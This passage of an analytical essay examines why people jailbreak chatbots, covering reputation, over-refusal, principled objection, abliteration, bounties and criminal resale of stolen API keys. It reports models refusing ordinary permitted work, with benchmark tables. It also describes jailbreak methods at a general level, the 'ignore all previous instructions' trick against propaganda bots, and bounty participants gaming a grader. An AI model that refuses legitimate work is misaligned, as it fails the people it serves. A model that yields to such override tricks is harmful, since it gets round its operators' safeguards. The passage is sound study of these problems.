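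Pliny told VentureBeat that he did contract work, including some red teaming. His reputation may have brought him the work, since a pseudonymous contractor presumably has little else to show a client, but he didn't say so. Paid work doesn't seem to have been his main motive, because Latent Space reports that he and his collaborator John V have turned down work for large companies and still publish prompt templates for anyone to use.

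### Leaderboards and prizes

On a leaderboard, the organiser decides what counts as success, so entrants earn recognition for skill or speed but not for shocking people. In the HackAPrompt contest, for example, a lurid answer instead of the required phrase would have scored nothing. A ranking also lets someone without followers prove their ability. The organiser can publish it while keeping the winning methods private, which appeals to providers because attackers get credit without other people getting the jailbreak.

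Pliny rejected a trade of roughly this kind when he sat out Anthropic's public challenge to break its safeguards, which offered a $30,000 bounty. According to Latent Space, his complaints included bugs in the interface, faulty judging and changing criteria for success, and he wanted the challenge's data to be open source. BT6, the 28-hacker group he leads, has made open data a condition of its involvement.

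His refusal suggests that the money was not enough for him on those terms. We can't tell from it whether he was defending a principle or protecting his reputation, because open data would have let anyone learn from the attacks and see who made them. A bounty that published all the data without names would distinguish the two motives, because someone who cared only about openness should accept it.

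Membership in BT6 brings a status that followers and prize money cannot. The group vets members for skill and integrity, so admission means that other accomplished jailbreakers have judged a person good enough.

### When Reddit closed the forum

Shortly before January 15, 2026, jailbreakers lost one of their largest audiences when Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, a forum of more than 229,000 users. The technology site PiunikaWeb reported the ban and one observer's claim that the community had received no warning. Reddit's notice cited Rule 8, which usually covers interference with the normal use of the site, though it isn't obvious how swapping ChatGPT prompts does that. Some users guessed that Reddit was protecting its data deals with companies such as OpenAI. RoboRhythms' *r/ChatGPTJailbreak Banned After Rule 8 Enforcement* called the ban a power move to discourage resistance, which is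 also a guess.

At about the same time, Pliny drew attention to new terms of service at X, due to take effect on January 15. PiunikaWeb reports that they forbid jailbreaking, as well as "prompt engineering" and "prompt injection" meant to override safety controls, and that X can close the accounts of people who break them. The terms clearly apply to anyone who attacks X's chatbot, Grok, but less clearly to someone who breaks another company's model and posts the result on X, as Pliny did when he announced his GPT-4o jailbreak. PiunikaWeb thought the two changes looked like a coordinated effort by the platforms, but the only real sign of this is their timing.

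Little is known about where the forum's reputation-seekers went. PiunikaWeb says displaced users were filling Discord servers and some were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms, but it gives no source or numbers. The claim is plausible because jailbreakers already had other places to go. *Do Anything Now* found prompts on several platforms in 2023, including two families of prompts that appeared only on FlowGPT, a prompt-sharing site. Pliny's Discord community had 40,000 members according to Latent Space, about a sixth as many as the Reddit forum. Jailbreakers also kept the attention of the press, as the coverage of Claude Fable 5 five months later shows.

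The closure probably hurt the forum's middling contributors most. Pliny already had a following outside it, and people who only read the forum could look for prompts on another site, but someone known only by a Reddit handle would have had to rebuild their reputation elsewhere. It is hard to find out whether such people stopped, because researchers would have to trace them across platforms where they may use different names.

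If many jailbreakers did move to Discord, their audience changed, because a public forum can bring in curious strangers, while a Discord server consists mainly of people interested enough to join. Members who have seen hundreds of alarming screenshots are unlikely to be impressed by another, so a newcomer would have more reason to look for an original attack. Providers would also find it harder to learn about that attack unless they had someone in the server.

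## Objection to refusals

People who jailbreak a chatbot out of annoyance may object to one refusal or to refusals in general. A bank clerk who is refused an example of a scam message accepts that chatbots have rules but thinks this request should have been allowed. A principled objector thinks the provider has no right to decide what adults can ask for, and would think so even if no chatbot had ever refused them.

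The clerk who wants a poster and the person who objects to refusals on principle differ most clearly in what they do once they get past the safeguard. The clerk prints the poster and goes back to work. The objector still has a complaint, because the chatbot will refuse the next person who asks. Someone who thinks novelists shouldn't need a company's permission, for example, may publish the jailbreak for them to use. Correcting a mistaken refusal can satisfy the clerk but not the objector, because the provider would still be deciding which refusals are mistakes.

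David McCarthy, whom Jamie Bartlett wrote about in the Guardian in April 2026, runs a Discord server for jailbreakers. This suggests a more lasting motive than the clerk's, since nobody needs to run a server to get one answer out of a chatbot. But it doesn't show what the motive is, because a server can also bring its owner company, puzzles and standing, as Pliny's may have done. If every provider dropped its rules, a principled objector would be satisfied, but someone who jailbreaks for fun would have nothing left to break.

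### When the refusal is a mistake

About half of the people in the UK survey who had tried to get past a refusal wanted the information, and some of them were probably right that the chatbot should have given it. Researchers call such mistakes over-refusal and first measured them by sending models harmless requests that look harmful. XSTest, an early set of 250 handwritten prompts, included a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. Tests with it showed that models often refused because they reacted to particular words, according to *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026). OR-Bench later extended the approach to 80,000 prompts. Across 32 models, those with higher OR-Bench safety scores generally also refused more harmless requests, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean identical rankings), as *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) points out.

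*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse protein-design requests that biologists might make. It used 47 sets of three prompts, with each set requesting the same work on three different targets: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and one from a toxin or organism under the tightest controls. Nineteen models received every prompt five times and refused 20 percent of the requests about ordinary human proteins. A separate set of 15 prompts asked for plainly harmful help.

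| Model | Refused: ordinary human proteins | Refused: tightly controlled targets | Refused: plainly harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

Grok 4.20 refused every plainly harmful request and few harmless ones, so the trade-off in OR-Bench is not inevitable. Mistral Large 3's results show that a low rate of over-refusal is not enough by itself. Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many harmless requests as Opus 4.6, with no gain in the other two columns, which were already at 100 percent. A biologist who complained about the added refusals had a good case. Refusals in the middle column are harder to judge because those prompts also describe legitimate research.

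Over-refusal affects some users much more than others. Anthropic reported very low over-refusal rates for Claude Fable 5 on prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. But according to the deeplearning.ai article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100 percent of biology and cybersecurity questions. When Fable 5's filters trigger, another model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer instead. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's statement that more than 95 percent of sessions involved no such switch. These figures are compatible, since the filters might affect a microbiologist every day without ever affecting a novelist.

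The problem may be shrinking. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong, says false alarms have become less of a problem since Fable 5's launch. Anthropic puts Opus 5 among the recent models with the lowest over-refusal rates.

Other refusals of ordinary requests are less clearly mistakes. Someone who asks how much of a common painkiller is dangerous probably wants to avoid an overdose, though a few people ask because they want to take one. An administrator who asks how attackers exploit a flaw usually wants to protect a server, but the answer would help an attacker too. If the provider forbids explicit scenes, a chatbot that refuses to write one for an author of adult fiction has applied the rule correctly, and the author disagrees with the rule. Like the clerk, the author wants only one request answered, but has to argue against the rule itself, as principled objectors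 do, to show that the refusal was wrong.

Explaining an honest purpose can make a model more likely to refuse. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* tested small models of the kind that courts or law firms could run on their own computers, and found that invoking legal authority increased refusals. It also cites a cybersecurity study in which stating explicit authorisation had the same effect. Providers have reason to distrust such statements, because attackers make them up. But if telling the truth about their jobs makes an answer less likely, honest professionals have a reason to disguise their requests, which makes them look more like attackers.

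Pattison and colleagues studied refusals that the older benchmarks could not detect. They gave 18 model configurations invented requests for help getting round rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, or that deserved an exception. One involved a journalist working under authoritarian censorship. The models refused 75.4 percent of the time, often after discussing what was wrong with the rule. Because these requests do involve breaking rules, a model that got better at recognising harmless wording would still refuse them.

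The figure probably overstates how often such refusals are wrong in practice. Pattison and colleagues kept only cases in which a reasonable person would see the injustice immediately, and the models could take the facts as given. A real chatbot has only the user's account. A tenant who calls a landlord's rule discriminatory may be right, or may have left something out.

### The argument against the right to refuse

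Some people object to refusals on principle and would do so even if chatbots never misapplied a rule. They mainly argue that adults may read what they like, that the information is public anyway, that a few companies should not set the limits of speech, and that filters make models dishonest. Each claim has to be judged separately for offensive or sexual text and for dangerous technical help.

A provider can accept that adults may read what they like and still deny that anyone has to write it for them. A bookshop that stocks no erotica hardly censors anyone if customers can buy it at another shop nearby. So this premise can't show that a provider must comply without the premise about a few companies. It is still a good reason for a provider to allow explicit or offensive stories about invented adults, since the main person exposed to them is the one who asked. But it doesn't support writing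 sexual text about a real colleague or working instructions for a bomb, because the people who could be hurt never agreed to the risk.

Sometimes the information a model refuses to give is already public, so the refusal protects few people. The usual reply is that a model can also select and explain information, correct mistakes and answer follow-up questions. Weidener and colleagues cite a test on which OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists in their own specialities. They also call it an open question whether strict filters prevent meaningful uplift (the extra harm a person can do with a model's help) or mainly hinder researchers.

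Objectors can't easily claim both that the help is already public and that refusing it does much harm. A refusal only delays the reader by a few minutes if a search engine gives the same help, and help much better than that isn't public. Textbook chemistry is public, but the kind of technical help that would make jailbreaking a model worthwhile to someone planning an attack is not. For fiction, it doesn't matter what is already public, because the writer wants a scene that doesn't exist yet.

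The complaint that a few companies set the rules is stronger. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals from open-weight models, objects that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, according to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report. Providers can answer that they are responsible for what their products write and that dissatisfied users can go elsewhere. Interconnects describes Fable 5's filters as quite sensitive and potentially frustrating, but accepts that Anthropic has the power to impose them.

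The RefusalBench results support both sides. Users do have a choice, because refusal rates for the same harmless prompts ranged from zero to 91.5 percent across models. But limits that far apart are unlikely to all rest on good reasons. Users also have less choice among the most capable models. Anthropic released Fable 5, with its filters, to the public instead of Claude Mythos 5.

Users can still reasonably demand a say in the rules, and providers could partly meet that demand by publishing the rules, explaining them and hearing appeals. This doesn't mean there should be no limits. An elected legislature might well allow adult fiction, but it would surely still forbid help with bombs.

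The charge of dishonesty depends on how a model refuses. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and sorted the refusals by whether the model said it was unable to help, said its rules forbade it, or said the request was wrong. Claiming to be unable is misleading if the model could have done the task. Citing a rule is honest as long as the rule exists. Most of the models usually said the request was wrong, which may be irritating but isn't a lie. Fable 5's main biology and cybersecurity filters tell users when they have been triggered, so filtering doesn't have to be deceptive.

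Users seem to prefer less candid refusals. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people to imagine having a harmless or malicious purpose and rate chatbot replies. Participants rated flat refusals worst and disliked "partial compliance" least. A partially compliant reply appears cooperative but is deliberately vague and never says that it is leaving anything out. It cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

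Objectors have a good case against partial compliance, whether the request was for a sex scene or a nerve agent, because the user may not realise that the model has refused part of the request. But an open refusal would address this complaint as well as a full reply would, because honesty only gives a provider a reason to admit that it is withholding something.

### Removing refusals from open models

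Some objectors remove the refusals themselves by altering an open-weight model's weights, a process called abliteration. Hugging Face, a site that hosts such models, listed more than 6,000 abliterated models in 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WYSU. These figures don't measure how many people run the models.

Weidmann justifies doing this by arguing that a model is a tool like a search engine, so the fact that criminals use it is no special argument against it. He also argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will stay powerful forever. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, doesn't share Weidmann's cause but sees legitimate uses for such models in cybersecurity research and in catching criminals.

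The harms are also real, though the evidence for them is mostly anecdotal. WYSU reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy a building. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* reports that abliterated models had almost no guardrails left in the pilot of a counter-terrorism benchmark, as one would expect of models altered to remove them.

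Weidmann's argument would permit too much. The objectors make a sound case for allowing explicit fiction, rude jokes and harmless biology. But someone who removes all of a model's refusals to get these also removes the ones about explosives, and anyone who copies the model gets help with explosives too. A model altered only to write adult fiction would serve novelists just as well, but it would not satisfy Weidmann, because somebody would still have decided what the model should refuse.

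Pliny calls himself the Liberator, and "liberating" a model can mean freeing its users or freeing the model. The claim that a jailbreak frees the model needs much more support, because it assumes that the model has interests, that refusals go against them, and that its output after a jailbreak expresses them. The last assumption is especially weak, because a jailbroken model is still doing what somebody told it to do.

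In *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, Ensign, Fish and Sleight (2025) gave models a way to leave conversations. Many used it, including in many cases where the model would not have refused the request. This doesn't show that models mind anything, since training could produce the same behaviour. But anyone who treats a model's behaviour as a sign of what it wants should hesitate to remove its refusals, because it may want to refuse.

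### Wanting something because it is forbidden

A refusal might also create a new motive. Jack Brehm's 1966 theory of psychological reactance describes the urge to restore a freedom that feels threatened. Its best-known prediction is that people want something more once they hear that they can't have it. A person motivated only by reactance would lose interest if the provider dropped the rule, but the clerk would still need the message. Pliny's remark that he dislikes being told he can't do something sounds like reactance, though it could also describe someone who enjoys a challenge.

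Most of the evidence comes from research on persuasion. PsyPost's *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* describes an analysis of 35 studies, with 10,658 participants, that tested whether messages that threaten people's freedom provoke reactance and so fail to persuade. The effects appear modest. Yu-kai Chou, a consultant, cites a 2026 analysis in which threatening language correlated with reactance at 0.20, and reactance correlated with persuasion at −0.23. Squaring these correlations shows that threatening language and reactance share only about 4 percent of their variation, and reactance and persuasion only about 5 percent.

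Chatbot refusals seem well suited to provoking reactance. Li and colleagues suggest that moralising refusals may leave users feeling shamed or provoked, but they studied the models' wording, not the users. People do dislike refusals. Pasch's *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (2025) analysed nearly 50,000 comparisons from a site where users choose the better of two answers. Refusals on ethical grounds won only 8 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for other replies. But a person can dislike a refusal without wanting the answer any more. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) measured reactance to a chatbot, but the chatbot was giving unwelcome advice, for instance about a salty meal, rather than refusing requests.

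Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, came closer to testing the effect of refusals. A model given nearly the same prompt will sometimes refuse and sometimes answer, partly by chance. Kireyev looked for such cases in public chat logs from 2023 to 2025 and compared what users did next. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and user group with enough data, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. In the other six, it had no clear effect.

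Refusals drove some users away and did not, on the whole, make users more persistent. Of the non-empty messages users sent after a refusal, 58 percent repeated or rephrased the request and another 20 percent used jailbreak-style tactics. Jailbreak attempts made up 6.5 percent of messages after an answered request, but people who already have their answer have little reason to try one. In one group of GPT-3.5 users, refusals appeared to increase further messages by 8.2 points, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Kireyev attributes this apparent increase to unusually persistent users, for whom a refusal was "friction to push past".

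None of this settles whether refusals cause reactance. People who left may have gotten the answer from another chatbot, which would also restore their lost freedom. Those who tried again may have done so only because they still wanted the answer. The logs also come from sites that attract enthusiasts and testers. A better experiment would show some people a refusal and others a technical fault, then offer both groups the answer for a small fee. Only the first group would have been forbidden the answer, so if it paid more often, reactance would be a good explanation.

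### Jailbreaking as resistance

Some writers describe jailbreaking as resistance to power. *Power at the Prompt* (2025), a master's dissertation from the University of Warwick, applies the philosopher Michel Foucault's term "counter-conduct", meaning resistance from inside a system of control, to a sample of about 500 jailbreak prompts and policy documents. This interpretation fits someone like Weidmann, but it is a weak account of motives in general because it relies on the content of the prompts. Someone who wants an obscene limerick may write a prompt about a rebellious machine because it works on the model.

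Day, Jezierska and Woodgate (2026) argue in *Ignore All Previous Instructions* that social media users who jailbreak suspected propaganda bots are engaged in peaceful resistance. These users reply to an account with an instruction to drop its task and do something silly. The paper's example is a screenshot in which an account that had been posting Russian propaganda responds with a cupcake recipe, revealing to readers that a language model is writing the posts. Day and colleagues acknowledge that the screenshot is unverified, and they do not test the practice.

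This probably doesn't count as a jailbreak. No provider forbids cupcake recipes, and the user gets past instructions from the bot's operator, not a safeguard against harmful output. It fits the definition only if the operator set the bot up to refuse anything outside its role.

This motive is even further from the clerk's, because the user has no use for the recipe and no complaint about a refusal. If the platform labelled the account as automated, the user would have nothing left to expose. These users object to deception because they believe people should know when they are arguing with a machine. Political hackers similarly act on grievances unrelated to chatbot refusals. Some users may also enjoy the trick or want credit for it, and the screenshot circulated widely.

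Day and colleagues are a little optimistic in saying that mistaking a human for a bot does no harm because the human will just be confused. A human who finds the request funny might post a recipe and convince onlookers that they are a bot. Mistaking a bot for a human may matter more. A bot that resists the trick could pass for a real person, as Day and colleagues concede, and better models will presumably resist it more often.

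## Security research and paid testing

Security testers mainly want the provider to see what they found, because they want flaws found and fixed, whereas users who try to unmask propaganda bots want the public to see it. If a provider never fixed anything, testers would lose interest, but hobbyists could carry on, and people who object to all refusals would welcome it.

People may want flaws fixed even when nobody pays them, like the hobbyists who told Inie and colleagues that they worried about models nobody had tested openly. Paid testers are harder to classify, because some would be content to collect the fee for a report that the provider then ignored. These testers are motivated by money, but they behave like other testers as long as the provider pays them better than anyone else would.

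### Telling a tester from a criminal

A provider can't tell from a tester's requests whether the tester wants the flaw fixed or exploited, because a good test includes some requests a criminal might make. Outsiders therefore judge intent by whether the person had permission, reported the flaw to the provider and refrained from using the output.

Honest testers don't always have permission. A student might notice a weakness while using a chatbot for coursework, try it a few more times to be sure, and report it to the provider. Nobody authorised the extra attempts, and the provider may suspend the student's account before anyone reads the report.

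People with permission to attack a model aren't always testing it. Anthropic has run several bounties, which are standing offers to pay for reports of flaws, and gave participants access to the target model. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) counted the queries in these bounties but left out users whose requests the filters refused 5 percent of the time or less, because they thought some of these users might have joined for purposes other than red teaming. One obvious purpose is free use of a good model.

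Reporting to the provider is a better sign, since fixing a flaw makes it useless to criminals. But fixes take time, and an authorised tester could claim a bounty and then sell the same jailbreak to a reseller, who could use it until the provider fixed the flaw. The provider would see only a prompt and thorough report. Anthropic describes an extortionist who claimed to have collected bug bounties from two of the victims, so something similar may already have happened with ordinary security flaws. A non-disclosure agreement would make the sale a breach of contract but wouldn't reveal it.

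Restraint is hard to judge from outside. A tester who gets a model to write attack code may have to run it on a spare machine to learn whether it works, which looks much like preparing for an attack. A patient criminal also shows as much restraint as an honest tester until committing the crime.

People who have permission, report everything they find and use none of it have usually given up what people with other motives want, such as a screenshot to share or stolen money. An exception is a tester who sells the same jailbreak to both the provider and someone else, which the provider would probably discover only if the jailbreak appeared for sale.

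### Salaries, fees, bounties and prizes

Providers pay for attacks in several ways, some of which depend on success. Staff on a red team draw a salary whether or not they break anything, so they can spend a month on an idea that fails. Contractors usually earn a fee for a period of work. A bounty pays only for a successful report, and a competition pays only the top performers. Companies also combine these arrangements. Cunningham and colleagues credit two coworkers at Anthropic with attacking its filters, and thank British and American government institutes and the nonprofit FAR.AI for attacking versions of them.

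The 2023 HackAPrompt contest drew a lot of work for little prize money. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 2,800 people from over 50 countries wrote more than 600,000 prompts against three models. The prizes were worth $37,500, or about $13 per entrant and 6 cents per prompt. The winning team received $5,000 and another $7,000 in sponsors' credits. Entrants solved nine of the ten challenges within the first few days, but nobody solved the tenth, which allowed only emojis.

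Before the public challenge that Pliny sat out in early 2025, Anthropic ran a private bounty on the same kind of safeguard, called Constitutional Classifiers. These are filters that the company trained on artificial examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic recruited attackers through HackerOne, a firm that runs bounties for other companies. Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people, chosen for their available time, experience and ethical judgment. About 183 took an active part, which meant sending at least 15 queries and triggering the filters at least three times.

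The participants had to find a universal jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They could earn up to $15,000 for each report, depending on how many questions it answered. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The prototype held up partly because it refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, which is too much for a commercial product.

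Anthropic later ran further bounties on improved filters, including some it had not yet released. Cunningham and colleagues count a serious weakness when one attack gets answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Attackers found 13 such weaknesses in the older type of filter, or one per 53,000 queries. An improved type that read each answer together with the question had about one per 113,000 queries. No one found a universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours of attacks on a version for everyday use that needs less computing power.

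OpenAI's bounties focus on biology. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered the top reward only to the first person whose single prompt got the model to answer every question. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept that rule but halved the number of questions. In July 2026, OpenAI replaced the GPT-5.5 programme with an ongoing private one and doubled the reward (OpenAI, 2026).

| Programme | Top reward | What earned it |
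|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt, 2023 | $5,000, plus $7,000 in credits | The highest score over ten challenges |
| Anthropic's private bounty | $15,000 | Answers to ten questions |
| Anthropic's later bounties | $25,000 to $35,000 | Answers to eight questions |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | $25,000 | The first single prompt to answer ten questions |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | $25,000 | The first single prompt to answer five questions |
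| OpenAI, July 2026 | $50,000 | A universal jailbreak |

A drawback of paying only the first person to find a universal jailbreak is that the second has done much the same work and holds something a criminal would buy, but can hope for only a small discretionary award from the provider.

### What the money changed

These programmes offer good evidence that money changes what people attack. Entrants in HackAPrompt aimed 49 percent of their 560,161 trial prompts at ChatGPT, which earned double points, and 41 percent at a model called Flan, which had its own $2,000 prize. Only 10 percent went to GPT-3, although it was the default model and had weaker defences than ChatGPT, and the organisers had expected entrants to concentrate on it. Some competitors found Flan easier to break on the early challenges, so the prize may not explain all of its popularity.

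The scoring also penalised long prompts, so teams kept working after they had succeeded. The runners-up tried 22,000 prompts on Flan, many of them to shorten a solution by one or two tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), which a fraudster would have no reason to do. One member of the team wrote that shortening the prompts was more fun, so the prize was not the only motive. By the end of the second week the team was exhausted, and it made little effort when the organisers extended the contest.

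Participants in Anthropic's private bounty also adapted to the payment rule. A computer grader compared each answer with a list of expected details, and half marks were enough for payment. According to Sharma and colleagues, the best reports mostly exploited the grader. Some participants reworded a question until it sounded harmless, and others produced very long answers likely to include some of the expected details, though either trick would be of little use to someone who wanted a weapon.

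Anthropic then raised the top reward to $35,000, paid extra for answers with at least 75 percent of the full detail, and paid less for jailbreaks that worked on only a few questions. Cunningham and colleagues say submissions improved when participants could see sample questions and the grading criteria. Anthropic changed several things at once, so the larger reward may not have made much difference.

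It is much less clear that more money buys more effort. In the private bounty, Anthropic paid out $95,000, of which almost $3,000 was for answering surveys. The rest comes to about $20 per estimated hour of work, which is probably less than most of these people could have earned elsewhere. They may still have been motivated by money, because a bounty, like a lottery, offers a small chance of a large reward. Against one of the later filters, a single participant found a universal jailbreak after 100 hours. If that person received the top reward of at least $25,000, the work paid at least $250 an hour.

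A fair test would offer randomly chosen participants different sums for breaking the same model. Comparing one programme with the next isn't a fair test, because the safeguards, questions and participants changed along with the reward.

If nobody wins a bounty, that shows only that the people it attracted did not succeed. Cunningham and colleagues tested an intermediate version of their filters, and no participant in the bounty found a universal jailbreak. Experts outside the bounty did find some, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

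### Weeks on one jailbreak

Valen Tagliabue was one of four HackAPrompt winners who co-authored Schulhoff and colleagues' paper. Three years later, Jamie Bartlett's Guardian article described him spending days or weeks on a single jailbreak and then disclosing it to the company concerned. The hobbyists Inie and colleagues interviewed in the first weeks of ChatGPT rarely spent longer than an afternoon.

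Some of that difference probably comes from the models. Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, told Bartlett that the effort depends on how dangerous the requested material is. This makes sense, because providers build their strongest filters around a few subjects, such as biological weapons. Difficulty varies within those subjects too. In Anthropic's private bounty, more than 30 reports contained answers to the easiest question, but only four contained answers to the hardest. So someone who spends two weeks on a jailbreak may be no more determined than someone who spends an afternoon, if the first is attacking a much better-defended subject.

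Tagliabue also spoke of the emotional strain of the work. A hobbyist can stop when it becomes unpleasant, so someone who keeps going probably isn't doing it mainly for fun. They may be doing it for the sake of safety, but people also put up with unpleasant work for money.

### Disputes over disclosure

Testers who want a flaw fixed depend on the provider to respond, and early exchanges were polite. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged receiving preliminary results from *Jailbroken* (2023), which omitted the prompts for its strongest attacks. When another group disclosed a set of attacks that summer, an OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times (2023) that the company appreciated the disclosure.

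iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report, summarises a security researcher's complaint that appeared in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in December 2026. In July the researcher, working with people from a computer-security team at Carnegie Mellon University, had described seven jailbreaks, two of which worked on Claude. Anthropic marked both as resolved. Shortly before the company's stock-market flotation, the researcher retried one of them, called Inception, and says that exactly the same prompts still worked. The researcher also says that Anthropic did not answer the emails reporting this.

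This is one side's account, though anyone with the prompts could check the main claim. The jailbreak may already have been public for 19 months, because CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) described an attack with the same name in April 2025 that affected several companies' models. CERT/CC, which belongs to the same university, passes researchers' findings on to the companies concerned. Researchers can use it when a company doesn't answer, or when a flaw affects too many companies to contact individually.

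The researcher's conduct is consistent with wanting the flaw fixed, because publicity can force a company to act when private emails have failed. It is also consistent with wanting recognition. Complaining close to a company's stock market listing would serve either motive, since bad publicity can hurt the company most at that time.

Providers prefer to keep jailbreaks private. Participants in OpenAI's July 2026 programme must sign a non-disclosure agreement, according to ThreatCluster's *OpenAI Doubles Biosecurity Bug Bounty to $50K Amid AI Safety Concerns* (2026). The case for secrecy is strong when a prompt unlocks help with a biological weapon, because anyone who reads the prompt can use it. But with secrecy, outsiders can't check a provider's claim that it has fixed a flaw, which is the complaint against Anthropic.

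Software researchers often give a company a fixed period, commonly 90 days, to fix a flaw before they publish it. This works less well for jailbreaks, because a company can block one prompt and leave reworded versions working, and a prompt that works on several companies' models stays dangerous until all of them have blocked it. A researcher could still keep the prompt private and publish the date it was reported, the type of output it produced and whether it worked when retested. That would put pressure on the company without helping many criminals.

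Researchers and providers also disagree about what counts as a flaw. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), Anthropic described the report that led to export controls on Claude Fable 5 as a potential narrow jailbreak supported only by "verbal evidence", while the US government said the report came from a highly credible partner. Katie Moussouris, who read the government's report, told The Atlantic she thought the model was working as intended (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic also rejected another researcher's public claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, the company found that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already available elsewhere.

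Anthropic responded by proposing a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks and opened a HackerOne programme for reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5. According to Quartz (2026), it is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, using four criteria: how much capability a jailbreak adds, over how broad a range of tasks, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon, and how easily others could discover it. Sensibly, none of these depends on the finder's motive or on whether the finder had permission. But the scale won't end disputes if providers score the jailbreaks of their own models.

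### Criminals who claim to be researchers

Criminals sometimes tell a model that they are security researchers. Securitricks' *How attackers are jailbreaking LLMs with CTF framing* (2026) reports that attackers have obtained working attack code this way and used it against real targets. The lie is plausible because many people who ask for such code are researchers.

A provider that refused everyone would make defenders' work harder. According to a passage Willison quotes about the Fable 5 affair, the prompts worked because they were defensive requests, and a model unable to answer them would be worse at fixing bugs and checking repairs. But criminals would benefit if the provider believed everyone who claimed a defensive purpose.

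Verification schemes, such as Anthropic's for security professionals, are meant to solve this by checking people before they ask. Guru and colleagues distinguish the work Anthropic's scheme covers from activity that the company's most capable models automatically block, such as developing ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay) or stealing data on a large scale. A defender who has passed the check doesn't need to persuade the model in every conversation, and has an account they wouldn't want to lose.

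But verification can establish only who someone is and what work they do. The bank employee in the opening example could have been verified a week before being dismissed, and might have kept access long enough to take revenge. A verified account is also more useful to a thief than an ordinary one, because its safeguards are looser. So providers still need to monitor verified users and withdraw their access when they change jobs.

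Verification can also shut out people who are good at finding flaws. A student may have no employer to vouch for them, and Pliny works under a pseudonym. A provider can still learn from such people without giving them looser safeguards, by accepting anonymous reports and testing the jailbreaks itself.

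## Profit from resold access, fraud and extortion

A thief who takes over a verified account can make money by selling access to willing customers. The thief can also use the model to take money from victims, perhaps by writing scam messages or searching stolen files for something worth a ransom.

Someone who resells access needs a way past the safeguard, such as a jailbreak or a stolen account, that works for as long as customers keep paying. A fraudster needs one only until the job is done, which may take a few hours. If the provider fixes the weakness after a month, the repair may therefore ruin the seller's business without the fraudster noticing.

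### Stolen keys and celebrity images

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' API keys to make forbidden images. An API key is a string of characters that identifies which customer's program is sending a request, so the provider knows whom to bill. These keys gave access to OpenAI's models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, including the image generator DALL-E. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that people in several countries stole the keys, built software around them and sold the result.

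Microsoft's public account of the case, *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, calls the group Storm-2139 and divides it into creators, providers and users. Creators wrote the tools. Providers adapted them and supplied them, often at several price levels, to users, who made the images. One tool let users describe the image they wanted on a simple screen, without programming. Another relayed their requests to Microsoft under a stolen key. Anyone could get the first tool from a public web page, so users were probably paying for the keys.

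In its public account, Microsoft writes that the group collected keys that customers had left exposed online. In the complaint, however, its lawyers allege systematic theft, though they acknowledge that they don't know exactly how the group obtained all the keys.

The lawyers describe seven users. They allege that four made sexual images of celebrities without consent, and that the defendants together made thousands of harmful images. The other three users don't appear to have made anything Microsoft forbids. They presumably wanted a good image generator without paying full price or applying for access. The sellers didn't need to share either group's motives, and if Microsoft had dropped its content rules, they would have lost only the first group as customers.

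It is hard to tell how much the sellers earned. The complaint mentions $1,000 and $5,000, but only as the minimums Microsoft has to show under the laws it invokes. An email to Microsoft's lawyers claimed that one relay had more than 3,500 users, but this isn't good evidence because several such emails came from suspected members trying to blame each other.

Microsoft says the scheme's main activity lasted from July 26 to at least September 17, 2024, and would have continued if the company had not replaced the stolen keys. A court later let Microsoft seize a website that the group relied on. Microsoft's lawyers expect the defendants to start again if they get more keys. This is plausible because the defendants would still have the software and the customers.

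### The market in 2026

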